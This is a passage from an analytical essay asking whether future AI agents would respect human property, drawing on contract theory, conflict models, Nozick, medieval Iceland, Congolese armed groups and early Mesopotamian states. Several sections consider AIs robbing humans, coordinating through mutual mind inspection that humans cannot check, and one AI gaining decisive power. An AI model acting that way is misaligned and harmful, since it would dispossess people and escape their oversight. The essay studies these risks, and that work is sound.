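The philosopher David Gauthier's theory in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) has a limit like Hume's. Gauthier tried to derive morality from bargaining among people who care only about their own aims. He argued that such people gain by becoming reliable partners, because others will then cooperate with them. According to Wikipedia's article on the book, he accepted that only beings with roughly equal or complementary abilities can expect cooperation to benefit them all, and that moral constraints will not protect horses. Horses worked for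 people for thousands of years, so being useful evidently isn't enough to secure protection if the stronger party can compel the work.

*As deficiências e o contrato social* (Nussbaum, 2010), an essay on disability, opens with a harsher passage from Gauthier's book. Gauthier wrote that old people had earned their care through earlier work, and that the main problem was disabled people whose care costs more than they could ever produce. Human retirees in an AI economy could say that they too had earned their care, by building the AIs, but the AIs would never have agreed to that bargain.

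Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that a theory built on bargaining can justify equal standing for all human persons in some respects, and decent treatment for many animals. The weak could gain these protections if some of the bargainers cared about them. Suppose nine AIs want human land and a tenth wants humans to keep it. If the nine value the tenth's cooperation more than the land, the tenth can refuse to cooperate unless humans keep it.

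Other philosophers reject mutual advantage as the basis of justice. The contract theorist John Rawls assumed that the parties were roughly equal in power and resources, an idea he traced to Hume (Nussbaum 2005). *Beyond the Social Contract* argues that Rawls should not have followed Hume here. In it, Nussbaum described people as social animals for whom the good of others is part of their own good. She pointed to the growing inclusion of disabled people in recent years as evidence that people pursue justice for its own sake.

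That inclusion has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) notes that the law requires only "reasonable" accommodation and exempts employers from undue burdens. Nussbaum's evidence also concerns humans, so unless AIs had acquired the same concern for others, it gives no reason to hope that they would protect people who could not repay them.

### Why robbing humans might not look like theft

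Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the pessimistic view to AIs in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are not sure that many comparable AIs will ever coexist, because one might overpower the rest or several might build a joint successor. But they also consider what would happen if many AIs lived under some rule of law.

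Two AIs could agree not to interfere with each other's property without first making a deal. This would be worthwhile because each could hurt the other. If they also agreed that most of the Earth belonged to humans, they would give up a lot and gain nothing if humans could not resist much. Human law treats animals in this way. It protects pets and some ecosystems because people value them, but people did not treat the dodo's habitat as its property.

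An AI that seized the workshop might still worry that other AIs would think it a thief, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely. They compare the AI to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn, because nobody who sees him do this concludes that he robs people.

Whether the comparison holds depends on how many AIs would rob humans. Suppose that 10 AIs in every 100 would rob anyone, including other AIs. The remaining 90 would never rob an AI, but some of them might rob humans. An AI that sees another rob a human could then draw these conclusions:

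| Would rob anyone | Would rob only humans | Would rob nobody | Chance that the robber would also rob AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 90 | 100% |

When an AI robs humans, other AIs learn nothing about it if every AI would do the same, as with the man and the hen, but the robbery is a serious warning if few would. If AIs had developed under human law, few might be willing to rob humans at first, so the first robbery would alarm the rest. But if several AIs got away with it and others joined in, each new robbery would cause less alarm.

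Taking property from someone the law does not protect can still harm someone it does. A man who took eggs from his neighbour's barn would be stealing from the neighbour, even though the hen has no say in who takes them. Similarly, if robot A had lent the workshop money, C could not seize the workshop without harming A. Assadi also says that an AI confident of its own safety would still lose if robbery threatened the people it employed or traded with.

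### Deals that humans cannot check

Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs might inspect one another's minds, or redesign themselves to make inspection possible, instead of having to judge one another by their conduct. An AI that had robbed humans could then prove that it would never rob an AI. Two AIs could also oversee the building of a third that both trusted. Humans could not take part, because they could not propose a trustworthy design or tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

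Wei Dai argued, in reply to Hanson, that merged AIs would need no law among themselves. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai concluded that working to carry human legal institutions into the AI era would therefore probably be futile. He added that even if many humans survived in retirement, most of the universe's potential would probably be wasted.

His reply depends on merging being easy and nearly complete. If AIs merged into five groups that could not merge further, the five would still need rules. Assadi told AXRP that he saw no point in merging. He knew of nobody who made practical use of averaging two models' networks, and thought it more useful to simulate a business partner in a thousand situations to see whether the partner would commit fraud. But Dai's AIs would merge by building a new agent to pursue both goals, not by averaging networks.

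Assadi has a better objection, which is that neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs might therefore have to keep predicting one another's behaviour from how they had acted in the past, including how they had treated humans.

Even perfect inspection would not settle whether humans were protected. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes taking part in the choice of rules from being subject to them. A law against theft can protect a small child's property even though the child did not help write it. Humans could benefit in the same way from a deal they did not understand, but they could not check that AIs had included them or stop AIs from changing the terms later.

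Yudkowsky and Soares use an imaginary city to argue that humans could not count on existing law to stay in force. The city is founded with a law that lets ordinary mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The mice own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power. They don't claim to know when or how this would happen, only that the arrangement could not last.

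The mice govern the city and own most of it, whereas Assadi expects humans to end up with a small share of the property, and his argument does not require them to rule. The city's residents would surely stop obeying the board. It is less obvious that they would rob a granary holding a thousandth of the city's grain if doing so made them worry about their own stores. The example is a stronger objection to Salib and Goldstein's plan, because that plan relies on human courts to stop AIs from becoming too strong.

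### Where AIs would draw the line

AIs could rob humans without frightening one another only if they had a rule for who may be robbed and trusted that rule not to change. Assadi illustrates how such a rule can change with the story of Martin Niemöller, a German pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. Niemöller became a dissident when the regime began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation.

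Assadi argued that a law protecting only those who do useful work would not reassure AIs that expected to become obsolete. Filan wondered whether progress might eventually stop, leaving a best possible kind of AI with no need to fear obsolescence. Assadi replied that the economy could still change, as children's crazes do, so the AIs best at making one toy might be poor at making the next. He also asked why humans couldn't stay useful by upgrading themselves if AIs could. Filan thought designers could make AIs easy to upgrade, whereas evolution had not done this for human brains. Yudkowsky and Soares think it unrealistic to expect enhanced humans to compete with superintelligent AIs.

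AIs might instead exclude from the law anyone who lacks some skill in coordination, such as reading one another's minds. Filan thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had every major advance of this kind. Assadi answered that some AIs would probably miss the next advance too, and would have reason to fear the AIs that made it. Once no advances remained, the most skilled AIs would no longer have that fear, though they might still need work from the others.

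A legal line that protected AIs but not humans would be especially dangerous for humans, because an ordinary AI would not expect to become human and so would not worry that the line might one day exclude it. Humans have long kept a similar line between themselves and animals.

Assadi asks why AIs would divide along that line rather than another. He argues that most divisions do not lead to war, and that wars of extermination typically come from irrational ideology or from forces that one side built up as a deterrent. He instead expects disputes between mixed groups, in which humans would have allies among the AIs, much as women did among men in Hume's example. To show why AIs without rights might turn on humans, he cites Haiti, where the first emperor ordered the killing of all the French in the country in 1804, after the slave revolt.

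Coalitions of humans and AIs would be less reliable once humans had nothing to contribute. Assadi acknowledges that coalitions might consist entirely of AIs when humans were more fully obsolete. Humans would then have no part in the AIs' conflicts, and the winners might take human property.

The line between humans and AIs could also be hard to draw. Filan told Assadi that he would count a digital emulation of a human as human, even though it would run on a computer as an AI does. AIs would have to decide whether such a mind could own property, and whether a mind that was partly human and partly AI could.

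An AI that watched other AIs rob humans might not know whom they would rob next. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they would only ever rob humans, and a 20 per cent chance that they would rob anyone who had become useless. If it also sees a 40 per cent chance of becoming useless while it still has property, the robbery adds 8 percentage points to its risk of losing everything. It would still gain on average if the AIs seized a tenth of the world's wealth from humans and shared it equally, but it would lose on average if they seized only a twentieth. If the AIs could inspect one another's plans and confirm that only humans were in danger, it would gain from the smaller seizure too.

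### What a much weaker party could sell

Assadi compared Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach to argue that very unequal parties can live under one law. Filan objected that AIs might find humans too slow to instruct and unable to grasp whatever replaced the joint-stock company. Assadi replied that the seller takes part in commerce at the level he understands, and that this is enough to protect him, provided both sides began in the same system of property. But a state stronger than Amazon also protects the seller. The comparison therefore shows that a shared enforcer can protect the weak, but leaves open whether the strong would create one that does.

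The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) questioned another common comparison, that AIs will not trade with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She argued that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or chasing other insects off crops. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she guessed that $5 would be enough to hire them. For that price they could probably clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. People cannot force ants to do this work. Grace thinks people don't hire them because they cannot tell ants what they want done or what they would pay, and because ants may not remember a promise for five minutes.

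AIs can talk to humans, so this obstacle would not apply. But ants can do things that people cannot, and Grace conceded that humans would at some point be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. An AI could also gain far more by robbing humans, who have land and power stations, than a person could by robbing an ant colony.

Grace thought even a creature without skills could offer to get out of the way. People would gladly put a plate of honey in the garden if ants agreed to leave the house. Humans could make AIs the same offer, but it might not earn them much. Suppose an AI values the workshop's site at 100 and could remove the owner by force at a cost of 4. If the law recognised the owner's title, the owner could ask for nearly 100. Without that law, the AI would pay at most 4 for the owner to leave quietly, and nothing once it could remove people at no cost.

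## Whether rivalry among strong agents ends in a single ruler

Assadi's reason for AIs to respect human property holds only while many AIs could rob one another, whereas Olson's stationary bandit requires that one competitor has already defeated the others. Much therefore depends on whether strong competing agents with nobody above them keep a standoff going, split into separate territories or fight until one rules the rest.

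### How a small lead can grow

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, Jack Hirshleifer (1995) defined anarchy as any situation in which rivals take and hold what they can with no authority over them. He thought it did not have to be chaotic, because each rival divides its resources between production and fighting, and this division can be stable. He saw the same pattern in struggles between nations, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, and gold miners' fights with claim jumpers.

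If A and B put efforts *F*ₐ and *F*ᵦ into fighting, A's share of what they fight over is

*F*ₐᵐ / (*F*ₐᵐ + *F*ᵦᵐ).

The share can be A's chance of winning the whole prize or the fraction of it that A gets, as Hirshleifer explained in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. The exponent *m*, the decisiveness of fighting, measures how strongly a lead in effort turns into a lead in winnings.

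Suppose A's effort is 60 and B's is 40. Suppose also that each always spends the same proportion of its holdings on fighting, so whoever wins more in one contest can fight harder in the next. A's share then develops like this:

| Decisiveness | First contest | Second contest | Third contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | almost 100% |

At a decisiveness of 0.5, A's lead shrinks until the two are nearly equal. At 3, B has almost nothing left after three contests, although it started with two thirds of A's strength. In Hirshleifer's model, anarchy lasts only if decisiveness is below 1.

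Hirshleifer also found that anarchy lasts only if the contestants' incomes stay above what they need to survive. In a simple version of his model, two equal rivals each spend a share *m*/(2 − *m*) of their resources on fighting, where *m* is decisiveness. If they have 50 each and decisiveness is 0.5, each spends a third on fighting and has 33 left. At a decisiveness of 0.8, each spends two thirds and has 17 left. If an agent needs 20 to keep its machines running, the second rivalry cannot last, even though decisiveness is below 1. Hirshleifer thought the collapse of anarchy could lead either to a single ruler or to "amorphy", a formless disorder in which nobody holds resources long enough to defend them.

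Nobody knows how decisive fighting between AI agents would be. It would be very decisive if a slightly better attacker could break into every computer its rival used. It would be less decisive if each agent kept copies of itself in many well-guarded places, because even a much stronger attacker would then capture only some of them.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, got the opposite result by treating each side as a group whose members decide for themselves how much to fight. Suppose one member of a group of ten could win 5 for the group by spending 1 on fighting. Its share of the gain would be only 0.5, so it would rather not fight. In Hausken's model, fighting and production can coexist even when decisiveness is above 1 and members need high incomes, though high decisiveness makes this balance less stable and reduces the number of groups that can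 survive together.

Which model fits AI agents better depends on whether the AIs on each side share a goal. A thousand copies of one system with one goal would not leave the fighting to one another, so they would act like one of Hirshleifer's single contestants. Members of an alliance of AIs with different goals would be inclined to leave the fighting to one another, as in Hausken's model, and their reluctance to fight might keep several alliances in existence.

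### Why several lords may be worse than one

In *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, Konrad and Skaperdas (2006) expect the usual result to be neither a standoff between individuals nor a single ruler. Their model starts with people who can be either farmers or bandits. In the simplest example, a farmer who spends a given share of the day guarding the crop keeps the same share of it. The best choice is to guard for half the day, which leaves the farmer with half of a half-sized crop, or 0.25 of what a full day's farming would produce. People switch between the two occupations until bandits also earn 0.25, which happens when half the population are bandits.

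Guarding together is cheaper, so someone can profit by hiring guards to stop the bandits and taking what the bandits used to take. The ruler also needs an elite corps to watch the guards and help collect the tribute. With a population of 100, and ten people in that corps under a single ruler, the example works out as follows:

| | Farmers | Bandits | Guards | Other armed men and lords | Output | Each farmer keeps |
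|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0.25 |
| One ruler | 72 | 0 | 18 | 10 | 36 | 0.25 |
| Competing lords | 50 | 0 | 12–13 | 37–38 | 25 | 0.25 |

The single ruler pays everyone else 0.25 and keeps the remaining 11. That profit attracts rivals. In the model, anyone can become a lord, and new lords appear until lords earn no more than farmers. Each lord needs warriors to hold off the others, and supporting these warriors uses up everything the guards saved. Even with no bandits left, output falls back to its level under banditry.

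These lords compete for land and the people on it, so their rivalry does not help farmers the way competition among sellers usually helps customers. Konrad and Skaperdas assume that farmers cannot leave, so a lord has no reason to attract them with lower taxes. Farmers keep only what they can hide or defend, whoever rules them. If a lord is better at taking crops than bandits were, farmers keep less than they did under anarchy. In one example, each farmer ends up with 0.15 under a single ruler, compared with 0.25 under anarchy.

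The owner of the workshop beside the three robots would be in a similar position, because land and a power supply cannot be moved to a better ruler's territory. Competition between AI enforcers would help humans more if humans could take their property and go elsewhere.

Farmers could also guard themselves collectively. Konrad and Skaperdas find that this would give people the highest incomes if there were no lords nearby. However, members of larger groups leave more of the guarding to others, so people prefer small groups, which must then defend themselves against lords. In an example with two lords, members of a group without a lord spend half their time on war, and in a group of ten, each ends up with less than a third of what a lord's subject keeps. They find no case in which such a group could survive beside lords, though they do not rule one out.

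AI agents might not have to keep their groups small. A joint enforcer that they only had to set up once could let a group grow large enough to resist a predator.

The prediction that there will be several lords also depends on how the model treats fighting. Konrad and Skaperdas consider only contests with a decisiveness of 1 or less when they work through the formula, and their lords do not use the winnings of one war to fight the next. The model therefore leaves out the conditions in which a small lead grows until one side has everything.

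Some armed agents might share power while others stayed outside. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) models leaders with armed followings who each choose whether to join a ruling coalition. Members respect one another's privileges and tax producers as a stationary bandit would. Those outside are warlords who, like Olson's roving bandits, take everything they can reach. The coalition's share of the economy depends on its size and on how much better its members fight as a group. If five leaders join and five do not, the coalition controls half of production when cooperation gives it no advantage, and three quarters when cooperation triples its weight in the contest formula.

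Van Besouw and colleagues find that a coalition and warlords can coexist permanently, whereas others had treated warlords as a sign that the coalition was temporarily unstable. They also find that more productive societies attract more warlords, because the coalition taxes them less and outsiders have more to seize. A rich economy of AI agents could therefore have an enforcer that governed its members well but could not stop robbery outside its territory. This would not be a shared enforcer, and a human's safety would depend on whether they worked inside that territory.

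### When there are too many equals

Power may become concentrated even if there are many AIs at the start. Freddie Papazyan's *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (2025) models rivals who repeatedly fight over a prize and invest in power between fights. Power decays unless its owner keeps investing in it, and building it quickly takes more resources than building it slowly. The chance of winning depends on the difference in power between rivals, not on the ratio as in Hirshleifer's formula above.

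With three rivals, the outcome depends on how powerful each is at the start. If all three are close, each has a strong reason to keep up, and they arm until they reach the highest level the model allows. If one is far ahead, catching up takes more effort than it is worth to the others, so they let their power decay. If two are close and the third is weak, the two leaders keep arming to match each other and leave the third behind.

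Equality becomes harder to maintain as the number of rivals grows. When *N* rivals are equally powerful, a small increase in one rival's power raises its chance of winning at a rate of *λ*(*N* − 1)/*N*², where *λ* measures how much power matters in a fight. It keeps up its power only if this benefit exceeds the cost of maintaining a little more. Suppose *λ* is 4 and the cost is 0.3:

| Equal rivals | Benefit of a little more power | Worth the cost? |
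|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 13 | 0.28 | No |

With thirteen rivals, each faces so many equals that extra power hardly improves its chances, and some stop spending resources on it. Papazyan proves that in a large enough society, only a dictatorship or a sufficiently small oligarchy remains stable. He offers this as an explanation for the "iron law of oligarchy", the sociologist Robert Michels's 1911 claim that power in any large group ends up with a few people.

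Two features of the model could make a large difference for AI agents. Papazyan's players live for one period and do not plan for their successors. If they were extremely patient, full and equal armament would be the only stable outcome, because they would give up resources only temporarily and benefit indefinitely. A long-lived AI might be that patient, but one that expected a newer system to replace it within months would not be. The model also leaves out alliances, though Hobbes thought weaker rivals would join together against a leader.

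An oligarchy of AIs would still have no common authority. Its members would be armed equals who would need some other way to settle their disputes.

### Nozick's protection companies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described how a single authority might arise without anyone intending to create it. He was answering anarchists who thought that every state violates people's rights, and he wanted to show that a minimal state could develop without violating any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes a minimal state as one that protects only rights of life, liberty, property and contract.

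In Nozick's state of nature, people hire companies to protect them and to punish those who wrong them. Eventually, clients of two companies have a dispute, and the companies disagree about who is right. If they fight and one usually wins, the loser's clients change sides. If each wins near its own base, clients move or switch until each company has its own territory. If they are evenly matched, they agree to obey a common judge to end the expensive battles. Nozick thought that in all three cases nearly everyone in an area would end up under one system, which he called the dominant protective association.

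Nozick's argument is weakest in the third case, where two companies accept the same judge. The companies remain separate, and either can refuse to obey when the stakes are high enough. The traders in Milgrom, North and Weingast's paper shared a judge who could not force anyone to pay. Nozick's argument yields a single enforcer only if the companies give the judge its own means of enforcement or cannot leave the agreement.

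Next, the dominant company forbids outsiders to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable or unfair. Other companies may claim the same right, but *Minimal State*, an article on Nozick's theory, explains that they cannot resist the dominant company when it acts on its own judgement. The dominant company therefore has the final say over the use of force against its clients. Nozick called such a company an "ultraminimal state" because it controls force but protects only those who pay.

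This step lets the strongest company judge its own methods. A smaller rival might investigate crimes more carefully and convict fewer innocent people, but the dominant company could still close it down. An AI enforcer might sincerely believe that every human court was too slow and error-prone to try its clients, and humans would then have no way to punish an AI that robbed them.

Nozick thought the company must compensate the people whose methods it bans, because the ban protects its clients from a risk but leaves those people unable to enforce their own rights. The least expensive way to compensate them is usually to protect them too. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) notes that Nozick needed two changes to be morally legitimate, from private companies to an ultraminimal state and from that to a state that protects everyone. If both were, a state could arise without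 theft or unjust force.

This is the most hopeful part of the argument for humans living beside AIs, but it rests on a moral duty. Nothing in the earlier steps gives the dominant company a reason to honor that duty, and the people it has disarmed cannot force it to compensate them. The compensation might also be small. Nozick required it only for the disadvantage that the ban causes, and a workshop owner who could never have punished a robot loses very little when the robots' enforcer forbids such punishment. Nozick's company also has to protect outsiders only against its own clients, so it would owe the owner nothing if an AI from another territory raided the workshop.

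### What happened in Iceland

Medieval Iceland came unusually close to Nozick's starting point. In about 930, the settlers founded a national assembly, the Althing, which made laws and held courts. Iceland had no king, army or police, so anyone who won a case had to enforce the judgment himself, usually with a chieftain's help. There were about forty chieftaincies. Every free farmer had to follow a chieftain but could choose which one, and a chieftain could sell or share his office.

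The system lasted for more than three centuries. By the early thirteenth century, about six families controlled most of the chieftaincies and ruled continuous territories, so farmers could no longer easily switch to another chieftain. From about 1220 these families fought one another, sometimes with armies of more than a thousand men. Håkon IV of Norway recruited rival chieftains as his followers. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted him as king and agreed to pay tax in return for peace and the right to live under Icelandic law.

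Iceland's history supports the prediction that power concentrates, but it also shows how slowly this can happen. Early on, winning a feud did not necessarily make a chieftain stronger in the next one, because farmers could leave a leader who asked too much. Many historians think a tithe introduced in the 1090s helped change this. Landowners who controlled churches could keep part of the tithe, which gave some chieftains an income that did not depend on farmers' loyalty. Once they also held territory, they could use the gains from one conquest to fund the next.

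The last step does not fit Nozick's theory, because no Icelandic family became dominant by offering better protection. After decades of war, the families came under a foreign ruler who already had a kingdom's resources. Konrad and Skaperdas's model of competing lords fits the final decades better, but it does not include a much larger power nearby. A group of evenly matched AI agents could face the same danger from a much stronger system developed elsewhere.

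### How quickly one AI could pull ahead

AI agents would be less evenly matched if an agent that led in one skill also tended to lead in others. Assadi notes that AI models that are good at mathematics also tend to do better on language and history tests. An agent that is behind in one skill is therefore likely to be behind in others, and may have no special strength to bargain with.

The speed of progress matters as well. Suppose A is three months ahead of B, and each agent's fighting strength keeps doubling at a steady rate. Hirshleifer's formula then gives A these shares:

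| Strength doubles every | A's strength compared with B's | Decisiveness 0.5 | Decisiveness 1 | Decisiveness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 54% | 59% | 74% |
| 3 months | 2 times | 59% | 67% | 89% |
| 6 weeks | 4 times | 67% | 80% | 98% |

The same three-month lead could therefore mean a near-even contest or an almost certain victory. If progress sped up, B could stay three months behind and still fall further behind in strength. B also might not know how far behind it was, because whoever developed the strongest system could keep it secret.

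Progress would speed up most in a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve their own software. Assadi's estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent chance starts from *r*, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AIs do all the research and *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If the first took 12 months, the second would take about 8.5 and the third 6. If *r* is 0.5, the same doublings would take 12, 24 and 48 months.

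Estimates of *r* are below 1 for soybean yields and between 2.5 and 5 for the semiconductor industry. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research, but he considers the estimates very noisy. He points out that researchers made those gains while getting more chips and data every year. During an explosion, the supply of chips would hardly have time to grow, and AIs would have to produce their own data. They could discover new facts about chess by computation alone, but not new facts about geography. Because of these limits, his estimate is much lower than one in two.

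Assadi told AXRP that a well-coordinated society of AIs would be as worrying as a single AI if it quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy and no longer needed it. He thought that one AI pulling ahead slowly, or twenty taking off together, would be worse than gradual progress by many AIs but less bad than one AI racing ahead alone. His 5 to 10 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that one AI ends up ruling the rest. In Hirshleifer's model, an agent with a modest lead can take almost everything if fighting is decisive enough, even without a sudden jump in ability.

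## What early states and rebel-held villages show about rulers' motives

An agent that had beaten its rivals would still have to decide what to do with everyone else. Olson's ruler protects people so that he can tax them, while Buchanan's islanders hire an enforcer to solve a shared problem. Olson's account predicts that rulers should appear where there is a lot to take and taking it is easy, and Buchanan's predicts that they should appear where the shared problem gets worse. Economists have tested both predictions, using evidence from villages in eastern Congo since the 1990s and from settlements in southern Iraq about 5,000 years ago.

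### Coltan, gold and the tax collector

Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, used two sudden price rises to find out what draws armed groups to a place. In 2000, demand for Sony's new PlayStation pushed the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006, as investors looked for a safe asset. Congolese armed groups had little influence over either price.

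Coltan is much easier to tax than gold. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of it a day, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A gold miner finds ten grams a day at most and can hide it, sometimes by swallowing it.

Sánchez de la Sierra's team reconstructed the history of 239 villages and their 411 mines from 1995 to 2013 by spending a week in each village with local experts and randomly chosen households. When coltan became valuable, armed groups fought over it. The share of coltan areas that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold areas. But the groups also settled at the coltan mines, guarded them and taxed the sacks of ore that left. A doubling of the world price raised an index of armed control, taxation and protection at these mines by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. The effect was concentrated near airstrips, from which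 traders could export the ore.

When gold became valuable, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent the money, on average ten hours' walk from the mines. A doubling of the price raised a similar index there by 0.33 standard deviations. The groups sold work permits, taxed food markets and set up tax offices. Miners could therefore protect their gold at the mine by hiding it, but the groups still collected taxes in the villages where the money was spent. By 2017, one group, the NDC-R, was taxing 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It held censuses and charged businesses a 10 per cent tax, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's.

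Whether villagers gained depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by livestock purchases, weddings and the number of people moving in. Welfare was 0.24 standard deviations higher under a militia than without a settled armed group, and 0.32 higher under army units, which ran their own illegal protection rackets. Armed groups might have chosen villages that were about to prosper, so he also looked at villages that rulers left because of a 2003 peace agreement. By this method, militias raised welfare by 0.71 standard deviations, while armed groups from outside the area had no clear effect.

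The outside groups provided security at mines about as often as the militias did, so protection alone does not explain the difference. Sánchez de la Sierra attributes it to militias and the army caring more about the population. This fits the village militias, which households considered legitimate in 75 per cent of cases. But the regional militias account for the gain in welfare, and households considered them legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases, about the same as the outside groups. The result shows that some self-interested rulers leave people better off, but it is weaker evidence of why they do.

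### What rebels did when they could no longer tax

Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues (2024), in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, studied what happens when such a ruler loses control. They studied the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group that grew out of the forces that carried out the 1994 genocide. It had weak ties to the Congolese population and a reputation for brutality. Yet in the remote district of Basile, which it controlled by 2009, it ran courts, collected taxes and rarely attacked the villagers. Attacks by any armed group were half as common there as in other villages. In one area, the village chiefs had asked the FDLR for protection, and it sent five or six fighters to each village.

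In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations sent about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters. The government had agreed to the operation as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in Basile had not prompted it. The FDLR left the villages without a fight and settled in the surrounding forest. The army was strong enough to stop the FDLR from returning to collect taxes, but spread too thin to protect the villages at night.

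Henn and colleagues compared the villages that the FDLR had ruled with others in the region, before and after the operation. In this table, the second column adds the estimated effect of the operation to the earlier average:

| | Under FDLR rule | After the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Villages the FDLR attacked in a year | 7% | 31% |
| Villages with kidnappings | 6% | 29% |
| Villages with plunder | 7% | 27% |
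| Villages with rapes | 4% | 16% |
| Taxes and stolen goods, per household per year | $68 | $44 |

The villagers paid $24 a year less in total, because the officials who now taxed them informally took less than the FDLR had. But they also suffered far more violence. The raids continued for four or five years, until the army gained firm control.

Revenge does not explain most of the increase in attacks. Raids for plunder accounted for about 90 per cent of it, and attempts to reconquer villages did not increase. The raiders used informants to find the richer households and avoided villages where the army was present. Other armed groups did not become more violent. Henn and colleagues found that the FDLR's attacks increased only in villages where it could rarely collect anything. If the group had been stealing simply because it had lost most of its income, it should have robbed more everywhere.

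A raid brought in goods worth about $5,465, while taxing the same village yielded about $1,490 a month. If a raid left nothing to tax, taxing therefore paid better for a group that expected to stay more than 3.7 months. In *On the Ends of the State* (2021), an earlier version of the study, a former fighter explained that those who pillage do so "because they know they cannot stay".

The government had recovered other villages through a peace deal that Sánchez de la Sierra also studied. Rebels gave up territory in return for places in the army, and the share of affected villages that suffered violence fell from 30 per cent to less than 10 per cent. However, the number of armed groups grew in the following years and many soldiers mutinied. Henn and colleagues suggest that people learned from the deal that they could win government jobs by threatening the state. Their evidence is mainly the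 timing, so this explanation is less certain than their finding about the raids.

People who wanted to remove an AI enforcer would face a similar choice. If they could drive it out of their towns but not keep it away, it might start raiding them instead of taxing them. If they bought it off, other agents might arm themselves in the hope of being paid too.

A ruler that protects its own taxpayers may still be dangerous to their neighbours. While the FDLR was guarding Basile, it was pillaging villages that it did not control. Inkstick's *Rebels with a Business Cause Part II* describes research by Krauser, who examined more than 3,000 mines in eastern Congo. Once a mine began paying rebels for protection, violence within 25 miles fell by 35 per cent, but it rose by 76 per cent in a band further away. Krauser argues that the rebels used the violence further away to show their customers why protection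 was worth buying.

Some villagers eventually armed themselves. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Social Origins of Militias* (2024) describes the Raia Mutomboki, or "Outraged Citizens", who emerged in 2011 after FDLR violence had become intolerable and people had demanded security from the state. The villagers could fight the raiders because they could get much the same weapons. Humans probably could not do the same against an AI enforcer.

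### A river moves away

In southern Iraq, the first states formed where rulers had less to take. Around 2850 BCE, the river that watered the plain changed course. *The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) compares the land the river had left with land whose water supply had not changed. There was too little rain to farm the dry land without canals, so a ruler looking for crops to seize would have done better elsewhere. But the farmers there now needed canals that crossed the land of several communities, and somebody had to organise the work.

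The study divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across. From archaeological surveys, Allen and colleagues worked out which squares belonged to a state in each of five periods between 3900 and 2700 BCE. These were the effects of losing the river:

| Outcome | Increase in probability | Average in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| The square belonged to a state | 13 percentage points | 6% |
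| A canal could water it | 12 percentage points | about 30% |
| The nearest city had a defensive wall | 10 percentage points | about 14% |
| Tribute records survive from the nearest city | 22 percentage points | 19% |

The first effect came entirely from new states, not from old ones expanding into weakened territory. States formed only where many people already lived and where villages lay along the slope of the land and so had to share a canal. Elsewhere, people could move to the river's new course or live by herding, and many may have preferred that to living under a king.

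The new kings seem to have had limited power. Each extended family group, or lineage, had long settled its own disputes and looked after its own ditches. A king headed the leading lineage and coordinated the others. The heads of the other lineages still governed their own people, collected the tribute and supplied the workers for the canals.

Allen and colleagues conclude that people formed these states to cooperate, but Olson's ruler might have dug the canals too, since he would have taxed the larger harvest. The findings are therefore strong evidence against rulers who came to seize existing wealth, but weaker evidence against a ruler who invested in order to tax people later. The archaeological periods also average about 240 years, so the data would look the same whether a community chose a king to build its canal or a strong lineage took power first and built the canal afterwards.

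A cooperative beginning also did not guarantee mild rule. Allen and colleagues accept that a government with the power to enforce decisions can use it to repress people. By about 2000 BCE, the assemblies that had shared in decisions were disappearing and slavery was becoming more important. Yet later governments provided canals. Across seven thousand years and six changes in the rivers' courses, a square of land that lost its river was 11 percentage points more likely to have a canal.

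### Crops that a ruler can carry away

Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021) argue in *The Origin of the State* that the rise of states depended less on how much food farmers produced than on whether someone else could take it. An older theory holds that states arose because farmers produced more food than they needed, and the surplus could feed an elite. Grain is easy to take because it ripens all at once and farmers have to store it, so a tax collector can come after the harvest and find a year's food in one place. Many root crops are harder to take because farmers can leave them in the ground until they want to eat them, and the roots rot soon after they are dug up.

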